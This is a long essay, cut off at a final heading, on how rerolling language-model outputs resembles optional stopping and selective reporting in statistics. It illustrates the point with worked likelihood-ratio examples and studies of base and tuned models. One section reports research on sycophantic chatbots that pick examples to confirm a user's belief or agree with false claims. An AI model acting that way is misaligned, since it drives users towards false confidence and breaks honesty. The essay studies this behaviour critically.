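# Rerolling language model outputs as optional stopping and the garden of forking paths

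## Rerolling, optional stopping and forking paths: the terms and the claim

Rerolling means discarding a language model's output and sampling another from the same prompt. A language model is a program that extends a text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Each step is partly random, so one prompt can lead to many different continuations. A curator reads the continuations and decides which to keep. Curators usually stop at the first one they like, which then becomes part of the prompt for the next continuation.

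People reroll language model outputs to write fiction, draft essays and get jokes. Some also reroll to think, and come to believe things they read in the text they kept. Rerolling then starts to resemble what statisticians call optional stopping, where a researcher collects data until the result looks right and then stops. This can produce an impressive finding from pure noise. Optional stopping is one of several habits that scientists came to distrust during the replication crisis, when many results in psychology, economics, medicine and other fields were found to be false or numerically far off. *The Replication Crisis* (Gwern, 2013) recounts this history.

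### How a model samples a continuation

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described the basic loop. The model takes in the prompt and puts out a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities, the token joins the end of the prompt, and the longer prompt goes back in. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these steps. For a prompt x and tokens y₁ to yₙ:

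P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an early chance choice can affect the rest of the text. If the first sentence of a story happens to mention a ship, every later token is conditioned on that mention. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge at the third word and stay different to the end.

Users can adjust the draw. The temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most probable token is drawn more often. Another common setting is nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced. It keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability, and drops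 the unreliable tail. With that share at 0.9, the third token in the example would never be drawn.

At temperature zero, the procedure always takes the most probable token, so a reroll should return the same text, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examined why. The main cause, as quoted by Willison (2025), is that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, and this can change the output. The variation is a problem for anyone who wants reproducible results, but it matters less to curators, who mostly leave the randomness on because they want it.

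### Base models and tuned assistants

How much a reroll changes the output depends heavily on whether the model is a base model or an assistant. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on judgments of which outputs are better. This further training makes the outputs less varied, so a reroll changes them less.

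Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token or, more loosely, the number of plausible options at each step. They drew 50 samples per prompt from base and tuned versions of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and from 12 to 1.2 in the largest drop at the start of an output. Because the options multiply with each token, a model with two options per token effectively has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different texts after fifty tokens, while a model with 1.2 has about 9,000. The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, even in base models, though unexpected material in the context can raise it again.

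A curator cares about how many different ideas a model produces, which the number of live options for the next token doesn't directly measure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, came closer to measuring this. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, for which every stage of tuning is public, generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, and estimated how many outputs differed in meaning. The effective number was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 after full tuning. The base figure is probably too low, because they ran every model at a temperature of 0.6 for comparability, and the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. On story prompts, one line of tuned models used far more varied wording than the base model, but its variety of meaning fell by more than half, so a reroll from a tuned model can be worded differently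 and still tell much the same story. Despite the lost variety, a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The gap in variety between base and tuned models widens with model size. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and compared attributes such as genre, location and the main character's name. The base models' stories became more varied with size, while the tuned models' stories became less varied. Asking the tuned models for several different stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.

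People have little reason to keep rerolling when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes an older example: when someone asked a tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a random number using one particular wording, it nearly always returned 63. The older version of GPT-3 gave a different answer each time at the same temperature.

### Retry, Loom and janus's account

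AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model narrates whatever the player attempts, gave many people a retry button. According to *Over the years, you have trained yourself to understand the human language*, an essay on the game's second version, it had more than a million players by mid-February 2020. The game then ran on GPT-2, and by the summer players could also use GPT-3 in it. A player who disliked an output could undo it and ask for another, or trim the part that had gone wrong. One player, in a message board thread titled *AI Dungeon*, reported getting decent stories as long as they immediately edited or redid results that contradicted what came before.

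In July 2020 Rafael Harth interviewed a character in AI Dungeon about ethics, and wrote in *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent* that he had "used redo a lot to get good answers" to the first two questions. He then tried again with the first answers he got, collecting ten responses in each of two set-ups. The average answers to those two questions were quite a bit worse than the ones he had kept. Few users at the time ran that check. Willison (2020) quoted one person who kept count while curating machine-written tweets and found that 30–40% of GPT-3's were usable as comedy, compared with 5–10% of GPT-2's. At those rates, a usable tweet takes an average of about three draws from GPT-3 and ten to twenty from GPT-2.

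Janus, a pseudonymous researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives a much fuller account in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, a proposal by Nicholas Kees and janus (2023). Janus started using AI Dungeon in the summer of 2020 and soon concluded that GPT-3's first output was usually far worse than what it could produce with luck and enough retries, each of which took 15 seconds. Often several continuations of one prompt seemed worth pursuing, but the game had no way to keep them. Janus saved them in linked documents, then in a branching diagram, and then built a web application that ran many copies of the game in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once.

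Around that time the texts improved so sharply that janus was "almost convinced" that the company had upgraded the model, or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither was true. The big change janus records from that period was to the interface, which now let the reader choose among a dozen candidates instead of one. Although janus does not present the episode as a cautionary tale, it shows an experienced user close to drawing a false conclusion about a model from texts that the same user had selected.

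Once janus had direct access to GPT-3, the next step was Loom, an interface that keeps continuations in a tree. The user can generate several continuations from any point, jump between branches, prune some and extend others. Reynolds and McDonell had described a similar tool in 2021, whose five test users had together produced the equivalent of thousands of pages. They found that curation alone could produce good passages, but that when generating was easy and editing was hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's text.

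Janus calls the core of the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". Rejection sampling is a standard computing technique that draws candidates from a source and discards those that fail a test, so the survivors follow a different distribution from the source. In Janus's method, a person applies the test by reading the candidates, and repeats it at each branch point, usually within a paragraph of the last. Janus uses a satisficing threshold, sampling until a candidate is good enough, so the number of candidates varies from under 5 on average to upwards of 100. The largest resulting tree had about 10,000 pages and its longest branch about 300, so someone who read only that branch would have seen about 3% of what the model produced.

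On this account, curation can raise quality and also select for any other property that varies between continuations, including the direction a text takes. Janus found it possible to steer "anywhere I wished without having to write a word". This requires varied continuations, which is one of janus's reasons for using base models almost exclusively. Janus could constrain any feature of the text, but only so many at a time, and did not choose or foresee much of what came out, such as an operating manual for a "Loom of Time" that appeared in a story before the software existed.

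Kees and janus's stated aim was to use language models for research without handing over control. They define a cyborg as a human and a model working together, with human preferences alone coordinating the thinking. The human should be in control because "the human is the only one steering". They offered this as a safety property, and it has obvious appeal as one. It is less reassuring about evidence, because if the human does all the steering, it is hard to say what they learn from where the text ends up.

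### Terms from statistics

One coin will do for all the definitions. Someone suspects that it favours one side, tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads.

The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the coin is fair. Here it is about 0.04, which is below the 0.05 threshold that many fields use for statistical significance. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. It is valid only if the tosser would have made the same number of tosses and run the same test however the coin had landed.

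**Optional stopping** violates the condition about the number of tosses. Suppose the first 20 tosses give 14 heads, for a p-value of about 0.12. The tosser adds ten more tosses to those 20, recalculates the p-value, and repeats this until it drops below 0.05. Each check gives a fair coin another chance to fail the test, so false alarms happen more often than the 5% the test is supposed to allow.

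**Selective reporting** affects only which results readers see. The tosser tries five coins, 20 tosses each, and writes up only the one that came out 15 to 5. If all five are fair, the chance that one or more of them gives a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is about 19%.

**P-hacking** is the broad term for trying samples or analyses until a result reaches statistical significance. The name suggests cheating, but people can do it innocently.

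**Forking paths** are harder to spot. The tosser has one coin, makes 20 tosses and runs one test. But the tosser notices that the heads bunched in the last ten tosses and tests only those, reasoning that the coin needed warming up. If the heads had bunched in the first ten, the tosser would have tested those instead. The tosser didn't retry or hide anything, but the p-value is still wrong because the choice of test depended on the data. The phrase comes from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

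### The claim, and where it comes from

The comparison with rerolling is about as old as public access to GPT-3. On 22 July 2020, a user named skybrian posted *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI (LessWrong, 2020). Skybrian worried that people were having so much fun that they had forgotten how easy it is to fool yourself. The software worked like autocomplete, which made it natural to "correct" a transcript into something more interesting. Because the output was random, a user could also keep retrying until a good reply came, and skybrian thought it would be "better science but less fun to keep the entire distribution". Even users who didn't retry would share only their interesting transcripts, and readers would pass on the most striking of those.

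In the terms above, retrying until a good reply comes is skybrian's version of optional stopping, the drawer is selective reporting, and trimming a transcript after reading it leads towards forking paths. The post, a few paragraphs long, does not work out these connections.

One commenter raised an objection that still has force, arguing that curated transcripts distorted less than critics' reports of failures. Selection might raise the rate of good samples from one in a hundred to one in one, but a bad prompt could lower it from one in one to one in billions, and critics were keener to share failures than fans were to share successes. skybrian replied on a narrower point, that picking the best of several outputs tests a different algorithm from the bare model. Generating and testing was legitimate if done consistently, but saving the rejected outputs would give a better idea of the generator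 on its own. Another commenter listed ways to disclose selection, such as noting where rerolls had happened.

Everyone in that exchange was arguing about what GPT-3 could do. The claim examined here applies the same reasoning to the content of the text. It holds that if the model has no stake in a view, and the curator stops when a text agrees with that view, then the stopping rule determines which view survives. Suppose a prompt opens an essay on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and 40% of the continuations favour the idea that they do (a support rate of 40%). Using the same model and prompt, a curator who leans towards that idea and one who leans against it will each get an agreeable essay within a few draws. Each may feel that thinking with the model has confirmed their position.

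Kees and janus argue for the premise about the model. They wrote that a base model lacks the preferences that would steer a text towards a goal, so it continues whatever is in front of it. In their view, tuned models differ because everything passes through the preferences and biases that tuning put in. So the claim fits base models best, and those models also give a curator the most to choose from.

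The claim requires a source that supports a view equally often whether the view is true or false, which might be called an indifferent sampler. A source with no stake in the answer may not meet this requirement, just as a barometer has no stake in the weather but still gives readings that depend on it. Whether a given model is indifferent on a given question is therefore an empirical matter.

The claim also assumes that the curator keeps sampling until they get a continuation they agree with. Janus describes rejecting texts for many reasons, including correctness and quality. A curator who stopped at the first well-written continuation, and judged the writing independently of what it argued, would end up with each view about as often as the model produced it.

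## How stopping at a liked output removes its value as evidence

What a curator ends up keeping depends on how often the model produces each kind of text and how readily the curator accepts it. Rejection sampling, the technique janus likened the habit to, combines the two in one formula. Hold the prompt fixed and let x stand for a whole continuation:

q(x) = p(x) a(x) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability that the model produces x, and the acceptance rule a(x) is the probability that the curator keeps x after reading it. Z is the sum of p(x)a(x) over all possible continuations, which is the share of draws the curator accepts. The result, q(x), is the probability that x is the text the curator finally keeps.

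The division by Z comes from the retries. The chance that the first draw is x and the curator keeps it is p(x)a(x). The curator rejects a draw with probability 1 − Z and tries again, so the chance of keeping x on the second draw is (1 − Z)p(x)a(x), on the third (1 − Z)²p(x)a(x), and so on. These add up to p(x)a(x)/Z, and the average number of draws is 1/Z. If the curator gives up after a fixed number of tries, the formula still holds for the sessions that succeed. It assumes a constant acceptance rule, so it fits less well if the curator gets tired and starts accepting worse outputs.

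Suppose 20% of a model's essays favour moral realism (the view that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks), 20% oppose it and 60% take no side. A curator keeps 90% of the favourable essays, 10% of the neutral ones and none of the opposed. The probability of keeping any given draw is then Z = 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24, so the curator needs about four draws on average to get an essay they keep. Of the kept essays, 75% favour moral realism.

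Someone who saw only the kept essays could not work back to the model's 20%, because a different model that favoured moral realism 75% of the time and never opposed it would yield the same mix if the curator kept everything. The kept text is a sample from the model and the curator together, so a reader can infer little about either without knowing something about the other. A patient curator can get almost any mix of the texts a model is able to produce by making a(x) proportional to the desired q(x) divided by p(x). Rarer kinds of essay take more draws, and a kind that makes up 1% of the output takes 100 on average.

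### When the model is indifferent

Suppose the 20% rates would be the same whether moral realism is true or false. A curator who wants an essay in favour of moral realism generates up to ten and stops at the first success. All ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the curator succeeds about 89% of the time. A second curator who wants an essay against moral realism succeeds equally often. If they work separately from the same prompt, both get the essay they want about 80% of the time.

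The likelihood ratio is the chance of this result if the view is true, divided by its chance if the view is false. Here it is 0.89/0.89, which is 1, so the result gives neither curator a reason to change their mind.

Rerolling removed no evidence in this case, because a single unselected essay would also have had a ratio of 1 (0.20/0.20), and so would a complete record of all ten draws. P-hacking, by contrast, spoils a test that would otherwise have worked. Here, rerolling raised the chance, from 20% to 89%, that the curator would get an essay they might mistake for support.

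The kept essay is still evidence about the curator. *The Bottom Line*, an essay on reasoning, describes a clever arguer who will claim that a diamond is in the box of whichever owner pays more. It calls the arguer's written conclusion "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid". A stranger who found an essay kept by one of the two curators could likewise tell which of them had kept it, but would learn nothing about moral realism from its existence.

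The ratio of 1 applies to the appearance of a favourable essay, not to the arguments inside it. A valid proof in the essay is valid however many drafts came before it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, which discusses the same clever arguer, warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. How much protection this gives depends on whether the curator's acceptance rule detects errors. It may also be harder to write a convincing essay for a false view than for a true one. If so, and if that difficulty affects what the model produces, the chance of getting a convincing essay depends on whether the view is true.

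### When the output depends on the truth

Suppose 40% of a model's continuations favour a view if it is true, and 10% if it is false. One unselected favourable continuation then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone who gave the view a 50% probability should move to 80%.

A curator instead allows up to ten tries and reports only that a favourable text appeared. If the view is true, this happens with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. If it is false, the probability is still 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.5, enough to raise someone's confidence in the view from 50% to 60%. With twenty tries the ratio falls to 1.14. With no limit, a favourable text is certain to appear whether or not the view is true, so the ratio is 1.

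Ten failures in a row, the outcome the curator hopes to avoid, would now provide the strongest evidence. They have a probability of 0.6% if the view is true and 34.9% if it is false, a ratio of about 58 to 1 against the view. A curator who keeps to the ten-try limit will occasionally learn a great deal from failing. If they instead resolve to continue until they get a favourable output, they rule out that result, and their eventual success provides no evidence about the view.

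Even if the favourable text is identical in the one-draw and ten-try cases, its value as evidence differs because the procedure differs. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they chose those three flips beforehand, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If they report every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%.

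*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, formalizes the problem by distinguishing a "naive" space of possibilities, which leaves out how the report came about, from a "sophisticated" one, which includes what the speaker would have said in each circumstance. Ordinary updating gives the right answer in the sophisticated space, but in the naive space it does so only under a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random. This roughly means that the speaker was equally likely to make the report in every situation consistent with it. Grünwald and Halpern showed that this condition holds rather infrequently.

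A curator's sophisticated space includes all the texts they would have rejected. *Updating Probabilities* concedes that the probabilities in such a space are not always clear. They are seldom clear for rerolling, because few curators could say beforehand what they will accept, and even fewer know the model's support rates.

### What the number of tries adds

The curator can recover much of the lost evidence by remembering how many tries it took. The table uses the same rates of 40% and 10%, and the last column is calculated from a starting belief of 50%.

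| First favourable text on try | Probability if the view is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 4.00 | 80% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 9.0% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 3 | 14.4% | 8.1% | 1.78 | 64% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 7.3% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 0.10 | 9% |

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, because failures are more common if the view is false. If the first favourable essay comes on the fifth try or later, the failures before it outweigh it, and the curator should believe the view less than before they began. The average wait for a favourable text is 2.5 draws if the view is true and ten if it is false, so a long wait suggests that it is false. The earlier ratio of 1.5 is a weighted average of the ratios for all ten possible counts, so someone who knows only that the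 curator succeeded can't tell whether the result strongly supports the view or counts against it.

*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches a similar result by another route. It treats arguments as data points scattered around a mean that the listener is trying to estimate. A point below the current estimate normally lowers it, but can raise it once the listener allows for points that someone has held back. A poor argument against a view can therefore strengthen belief in it if the listener expected a better one. Similarly, a feeble essay counts against the view it supports if it was the best of twenty attempts.

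In the table, the curator rejects a text only when it fails to favour the view. Real curators also reject texts for clumsy prose or a dull opening. If they reject half the favourable texts for such reasons, each try yields an acceptable text 20% of the time when the view is true and 5% when it is false. Success on the first try still has a ratio of 4, but each rejection is weaker evidence against the view, so success on the fifth try has a ratio of about 2 instead of 0.79.

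A record of what the rejected texts argued is more informative than a count of them. If none of the four rejected essays favoured the view, the likelihood ratio after a success on the fifth try is 0.79. If two of them favoured it but the curator rejected them for their writing, three of the five draws were favourable and the ratio is about 28. With that record, the ratio is the same whether the curator stopped at the first success or planned five draws from the start, although statisticians disagree about whether to ignore the stopping rule in that case.

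### Taking a selected text at face value

A curator who ignores the rejected outputs will treat every kept text as if it were unselected. In the 40-and-10 example, three kept essays on the same view, each from a fresh round of rerolling, would seem to give a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 98%. But if the curator always rerolled until they succeeded, the true ratio is 1.

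Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed a closely related error, in which the chatbot selects the evidence. A user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and it replies with examples drawn as if the hypothesis were true. The user takes them for an unbiased sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. They proved that the average belief in each hypothesis across users does not change, but individual users become more and more confident of whichever hypothesis they brought. This happens even to users with no bias towards their own ideas, because they are mistaken about where the examples came from.

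To test this, they asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers must be even. A chatbot supplied more sequences over three rounds. When these came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot chose sequences that fitted the participant's current guess, 8.4% found it. Participants whose chatbot had no instructions on choosing sequences did no better, at 5.9%. Both the random and the confirming sequences were supposed to obey the true rule, so true examples can mislead a user if they are selected to fit what the user already thinks.

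Among participants who saw sequences chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule. This was not significantly better than the confirming group, so avoiding agreement was not enough to match the random list. The random group also had the most missing data, with 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. This difference makes the size of the gap less certain.

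*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a model in which the chatbot sometimes picks whichever reply will most strengthen the user's stated belief, true or not. A user who reasons perfectly but believes the chatbot is impartial can still become confident of something false. Curators are better placed to correct for the selection than the users in either model, because they made it and saw what they discarded, but they may not use that information.

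### Whether a model is an indifferent source

Every ratio above depends on two support rates, one if the view is true and one if it is false. Sampling lets a curator estimate only the rate the model actually has. They can't sample the rate it would have in the other case, so they need other evidence to judge whether the model tends to support true views more often than false ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that a base model's support rate for a view, the share of sampled outputs that favor it, automatically tracks whether the view is true. The rate reflects how documents that begin like the prompt tend to continue. *Cyborgism* points out that maximally correct answers are only a small fraction of the ways a document starting with a question could continue. A prompt that reads like a journal article and one that reads like a forum post may produce very different support rates for moral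 realism, though its truth doesn't depend on the prompt. One commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* recommended rewording a prompt several ways to see how much the output changed. Another noted that at temperature zero GPT-3 could give the same wrong answer every time, even where sampling many answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one.

A model also may not have a fixed opinion for rerolling to uncover. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. It never chose an object, and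 each reply only had to be consistent with the conversation so far. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turned a reduced version of the game into a web application for students and compared it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version, in which the answer emerges from the questions.

A curator who rerolls an essay on moral realism may be in the same position as that player. Each essay reads as if written by someone with a settled view, but the next can read as if written by someone else, and the kept essay is no more the model's real opinion than the first object was the real object. As Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged, the comparison has limits, because a chatbot could write the object down in a hidden monologue before the game began and would then have something to reveal.

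Even when a model has no fixed opinion, the spread of its answers can be informative. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot that is making things up gives answers that vary widely in meaning when the user regenerates them, while one that has learned false information from its training data repeats it consistently. Their example is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which would keep naming France, the 2018 winner, as champion. The support rate for France would be close to 100%, even though the answer is wrong. Agreement between draws can therefore distinguish a stable answer from an improvised one, but it doesn't show that the stable answer is true. A curator who keeps only one text also discards the evidence of whether the answer was stable.

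For questions of fact, though, there is strong evidence that how often a base model repeats an answer can indicate how likely that answer is to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the share of draws that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, the two figures nearly always matched closely. For example, on questions where about 70% of the draws agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models did as well on this measure as large ones.

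The proposed explanation is that training penalises any easily corrected mismatch between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. A model that gives its most common answer 70% of the time, when that answer is right only 60% of the time, would predict its training text better by giving it less often. Training can correct this only if the model has some representation of how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a problem that takes many steps. Consistent with this, base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy warranted.

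If the same calibration held for questions with only two possible answers, then when the model split 70 to 30, the majority answer would be right 70% of the time. A curator who preferred the minority answer would get it after 3.3 draws on average, and it would have a 30% chance of being right, though the kept text might look no different from a majority one. A single unselected draw would favour its own answer by a ratio of only about 1.4, while knowing the split would give odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3, for the majority answer. Further draws could not improve on those odds, because they only measure the split more precisely. A curator who keeps only the preferred answer throws away the evidence from the split. In the 40-and-10 example, enough draws would settle the question completely. The example therefore overstates what rerolling with good records can show, since real models sometimes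 give a false view a high support rate.

Tuning weakens the link between support rate and accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found many tuned models overconfident. In one model family, training on example responses left calibration fairly good, but training on preferences between responses damaged it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Formatting the prompt as a chat made the error slightly worse. A tuned model may therefore be right more often than its base version, even though near-unanimous agreement among its draws is a poorer guide to whether a particular answer is right.

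These experiments use trivia and mathematics questions, which have answer keys. They don't cover questions without answer keys, such as whether moral realism is true, which a curator is most likely to explore by rerolling. The support rate for moral realism might carry some information about its truth, provided that the people who wrote the training text were more likely to hold the view if it were true. But it might equally reflect which philosophers wrote most or how the prompt began. Calibration on trivia can't show which explanation is right, so both indifference and its denial remain assumptions for contested views.

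The curator can also influence the support rate before drawing any outputs. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Batista and Griffiths, found that adding a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, across seven model families. A curator who mentions their own view in the prompt may get a favourable text on the first try. That text would have a ratio of 4 in the table above, but if the model would have agreed with either view, the ratio is 1, and the number of tries does not show the difference.

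## How rerolling compares with optional stopping in statistics

With optional stopping, a significance test at the 5% level gives false positives more than 5% of the time. In 1940 the mathematician William Feller discussed whether stopping at a favourable moment might explain some results of card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception. Statisticians then argued about optional stopping for years with few figures for how much it mattered, until Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated some in 1969.

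### Why repeated looks inflate false positives

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin up to ten times, tests it after every toss, and stops if the p-value is below 0.05. The first five tosses can't produce a false positive, because even five heads in a row has a p-value of 0.0625. Six tosses that all land the same way have a p-value of 0.031, and a fair coin does this 3.1% of the time. The next chance for a false positive comes at nine tosses, when an 8-to-1 split is significant. Some of those splits begin with six identical tosses and have already been counted, but the rest add 2.3 percentage points. The tenth toss adds nothing, because any sequence that is significant at ten tosses was already significant at nine. The total false-positive rate is about 5.5%, more than double the 2.1% rate of a single test after ten tosses.

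*Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces figures from Armitage, McPherson and Rowe that include the same 5.5%. With a test after every coin toss, the false-positive rate rises to 10.7% by twenty tosses and 22.7% by a hundred. The rates are higher for measurements on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, because even the earliest tests can give a false positive. For these measurements, the rate is 19.4% with ten tests and 37.4% with a hundred.

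Other sources give similar figures for ten looks. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that McPherson put it at nearly 20%. A textbook chapter, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, gives about 19%, based on 10,000 simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, with a test after every 30 patients.

Later looks add less to the false-positive rate than earlier ones because successive looks share most of their data. With equally spaced looks, the correlation between the test results at looks j and k is √(j/k), where j is the earlier look. This correlation is 0.32 between the first and tenth looks and 0.95 between the ninth and tenth, so the tenth is nearly a repeat of the ninth. The false-positive rate still keeps rising, and a researcher who can continue indefinitely is certain to reach any fixed level of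 significance eventually, even if there is no effect. The statistician I. J. Good used to say that such a researcher could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed psychologists how much this mattered in practice. It simulated several common research habits 15,000 times each, using random data with no effect. For one habit, the simulated researcher collected 20 observations in each of two conditions, tested for a difference, and added 10 more per condition if the result was not significant. The option of a second test raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. A researcher who started with 10 observations per condition and tested again after each additional observation per condition, up to 50, got a false positive 22.1% of the time. Testing after every 20 instead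 reduced this to 12.7%.

Simmons and colleagues also cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. Many of their own colleagues thought this had a trivial effect on false positives, perhaps partly because they mistakenly believed that a result that is significant in a small sample would remain so in a larger one. In the paper's illustration, the p-value drops below 0.05 and then rises above it as more data come in, so a researcher who stopped at the low point would not see the later rise. When they combined optional stopping with three other freedoms, such as measuring two outcomes and dropping a condition, the false-positive rate reached 60.7%.

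A researcher who plans the number of looks at the data can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each look. For ten looks, McPherson's note gave a threshold of 1.07%. No constant threshold can do this if the number of looks is unlimited, as *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows for online experiments with no set end.

### Accumulating data and fresh samples

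A researcher who practises optional stopping keeps all the data. If the first 20 observations are disappointing, they remain in the dataset, and a later lucky run has to be strong enough to outweigh them. A curator who rerolls starts again from the same prompt each time, so a rejected continuation has no effect on the next one, and it does not appear alongside the text that the curator keeps.

In science, the closest equivalent to rerolling is running a complete new experiment after each failure and publishing only the one that worked. These experiments share no data, so at the 5% significance level the chance of at least one false positive in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The table compares this with Ludbrook's figures for continuous measurements.

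| Looks or attempts | All data kept and tested together | Fresh sample each time, best one reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |

After ten attempts, drawing a fresh sample each time is about twice as likely to produce a false positive as adding to the same data. After a hundred, fresh samples are almost certain to produce one, while a researcher who keeps the data still has a better than even chance of finding nothing. For a curator, the 5% corresponds to the chance that a single continuation looks like support when it isn't. That chance can be much higher than 5%, as with the 20% support rate that gave each of two opposed curators an 89% chance of success within ten tries.

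Rerolling therefore resembles optional stopping, because the decision to stop depends on the result, and selective reporting, because the earlier results go unreported. Omitting those results does more damage than the stopping rule, but it is also easier to avoid. Loom saves rejected continuations, so a curator who uses it can report the whole tree or only the favourite branch.

Keeping the record does not remove every distortion. *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) points out that a rule of stopping at extreme values biases estimates towards the extreme, whatever kind of statistics the researcher uses. Suppose 10% of a model's continuations favour a view, and a curator samples until the first favourable one. The curator then estimates the support rate as the favourable share of that session's draws. A session that succeeds on the first draw gives 100%, one that succeeds on the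 second gives 50%, and so on. The average of these estimates is about 26%. The curator can bring the estimate back towards 10% by pooling many sessions and dividing the total number of favourable draws by the total number of draws. Someone who sees only the kept texts would put the rate at 100%.

Michaillat and McCloskey (2022), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, analysed the version of p-hacking that most resembles rerolling. In their model, a researcher collects a new sample, tests it separately from the earlier ones, and can repeat this until a deadline. The researcher then reports only the best result. The researcher's best strategy is to continue until a result is significant. Critics can uncover other kinds of p-hacking by running different analyses on the published data, but Michaillat and McCloskey call this kind undetectable.

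Michaillat and McCloskey looked for a threshold that gives the right false-positive rate after researchers have adjusted to it. Researchers who face a stricter threshold will collect more samples, so a correction based on the number they usually collect would not be strict enough. Theright threshold equals the usual significance level divided by the average number of samples researchers collect when they face that threshold. Using evidence on the life cycle of studies in the social and medical sciences, they estimated how likely researchers are to complete each sample before the deadline. This put the average number of samples at about five, so a nominal 5% test should use a threshold of about 1%.

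Curators can collect samples far faster. A retry in AI Dungeon took janus 15 seconds. If a curator has a 99% chance of having the time and patience for each further draw, the same formula requires dividing by about 95. If a reader makes a fixed allowance for rerolling, such as assuming five tries behind every text, the curator can still make fifty.

### The Bayesian objection

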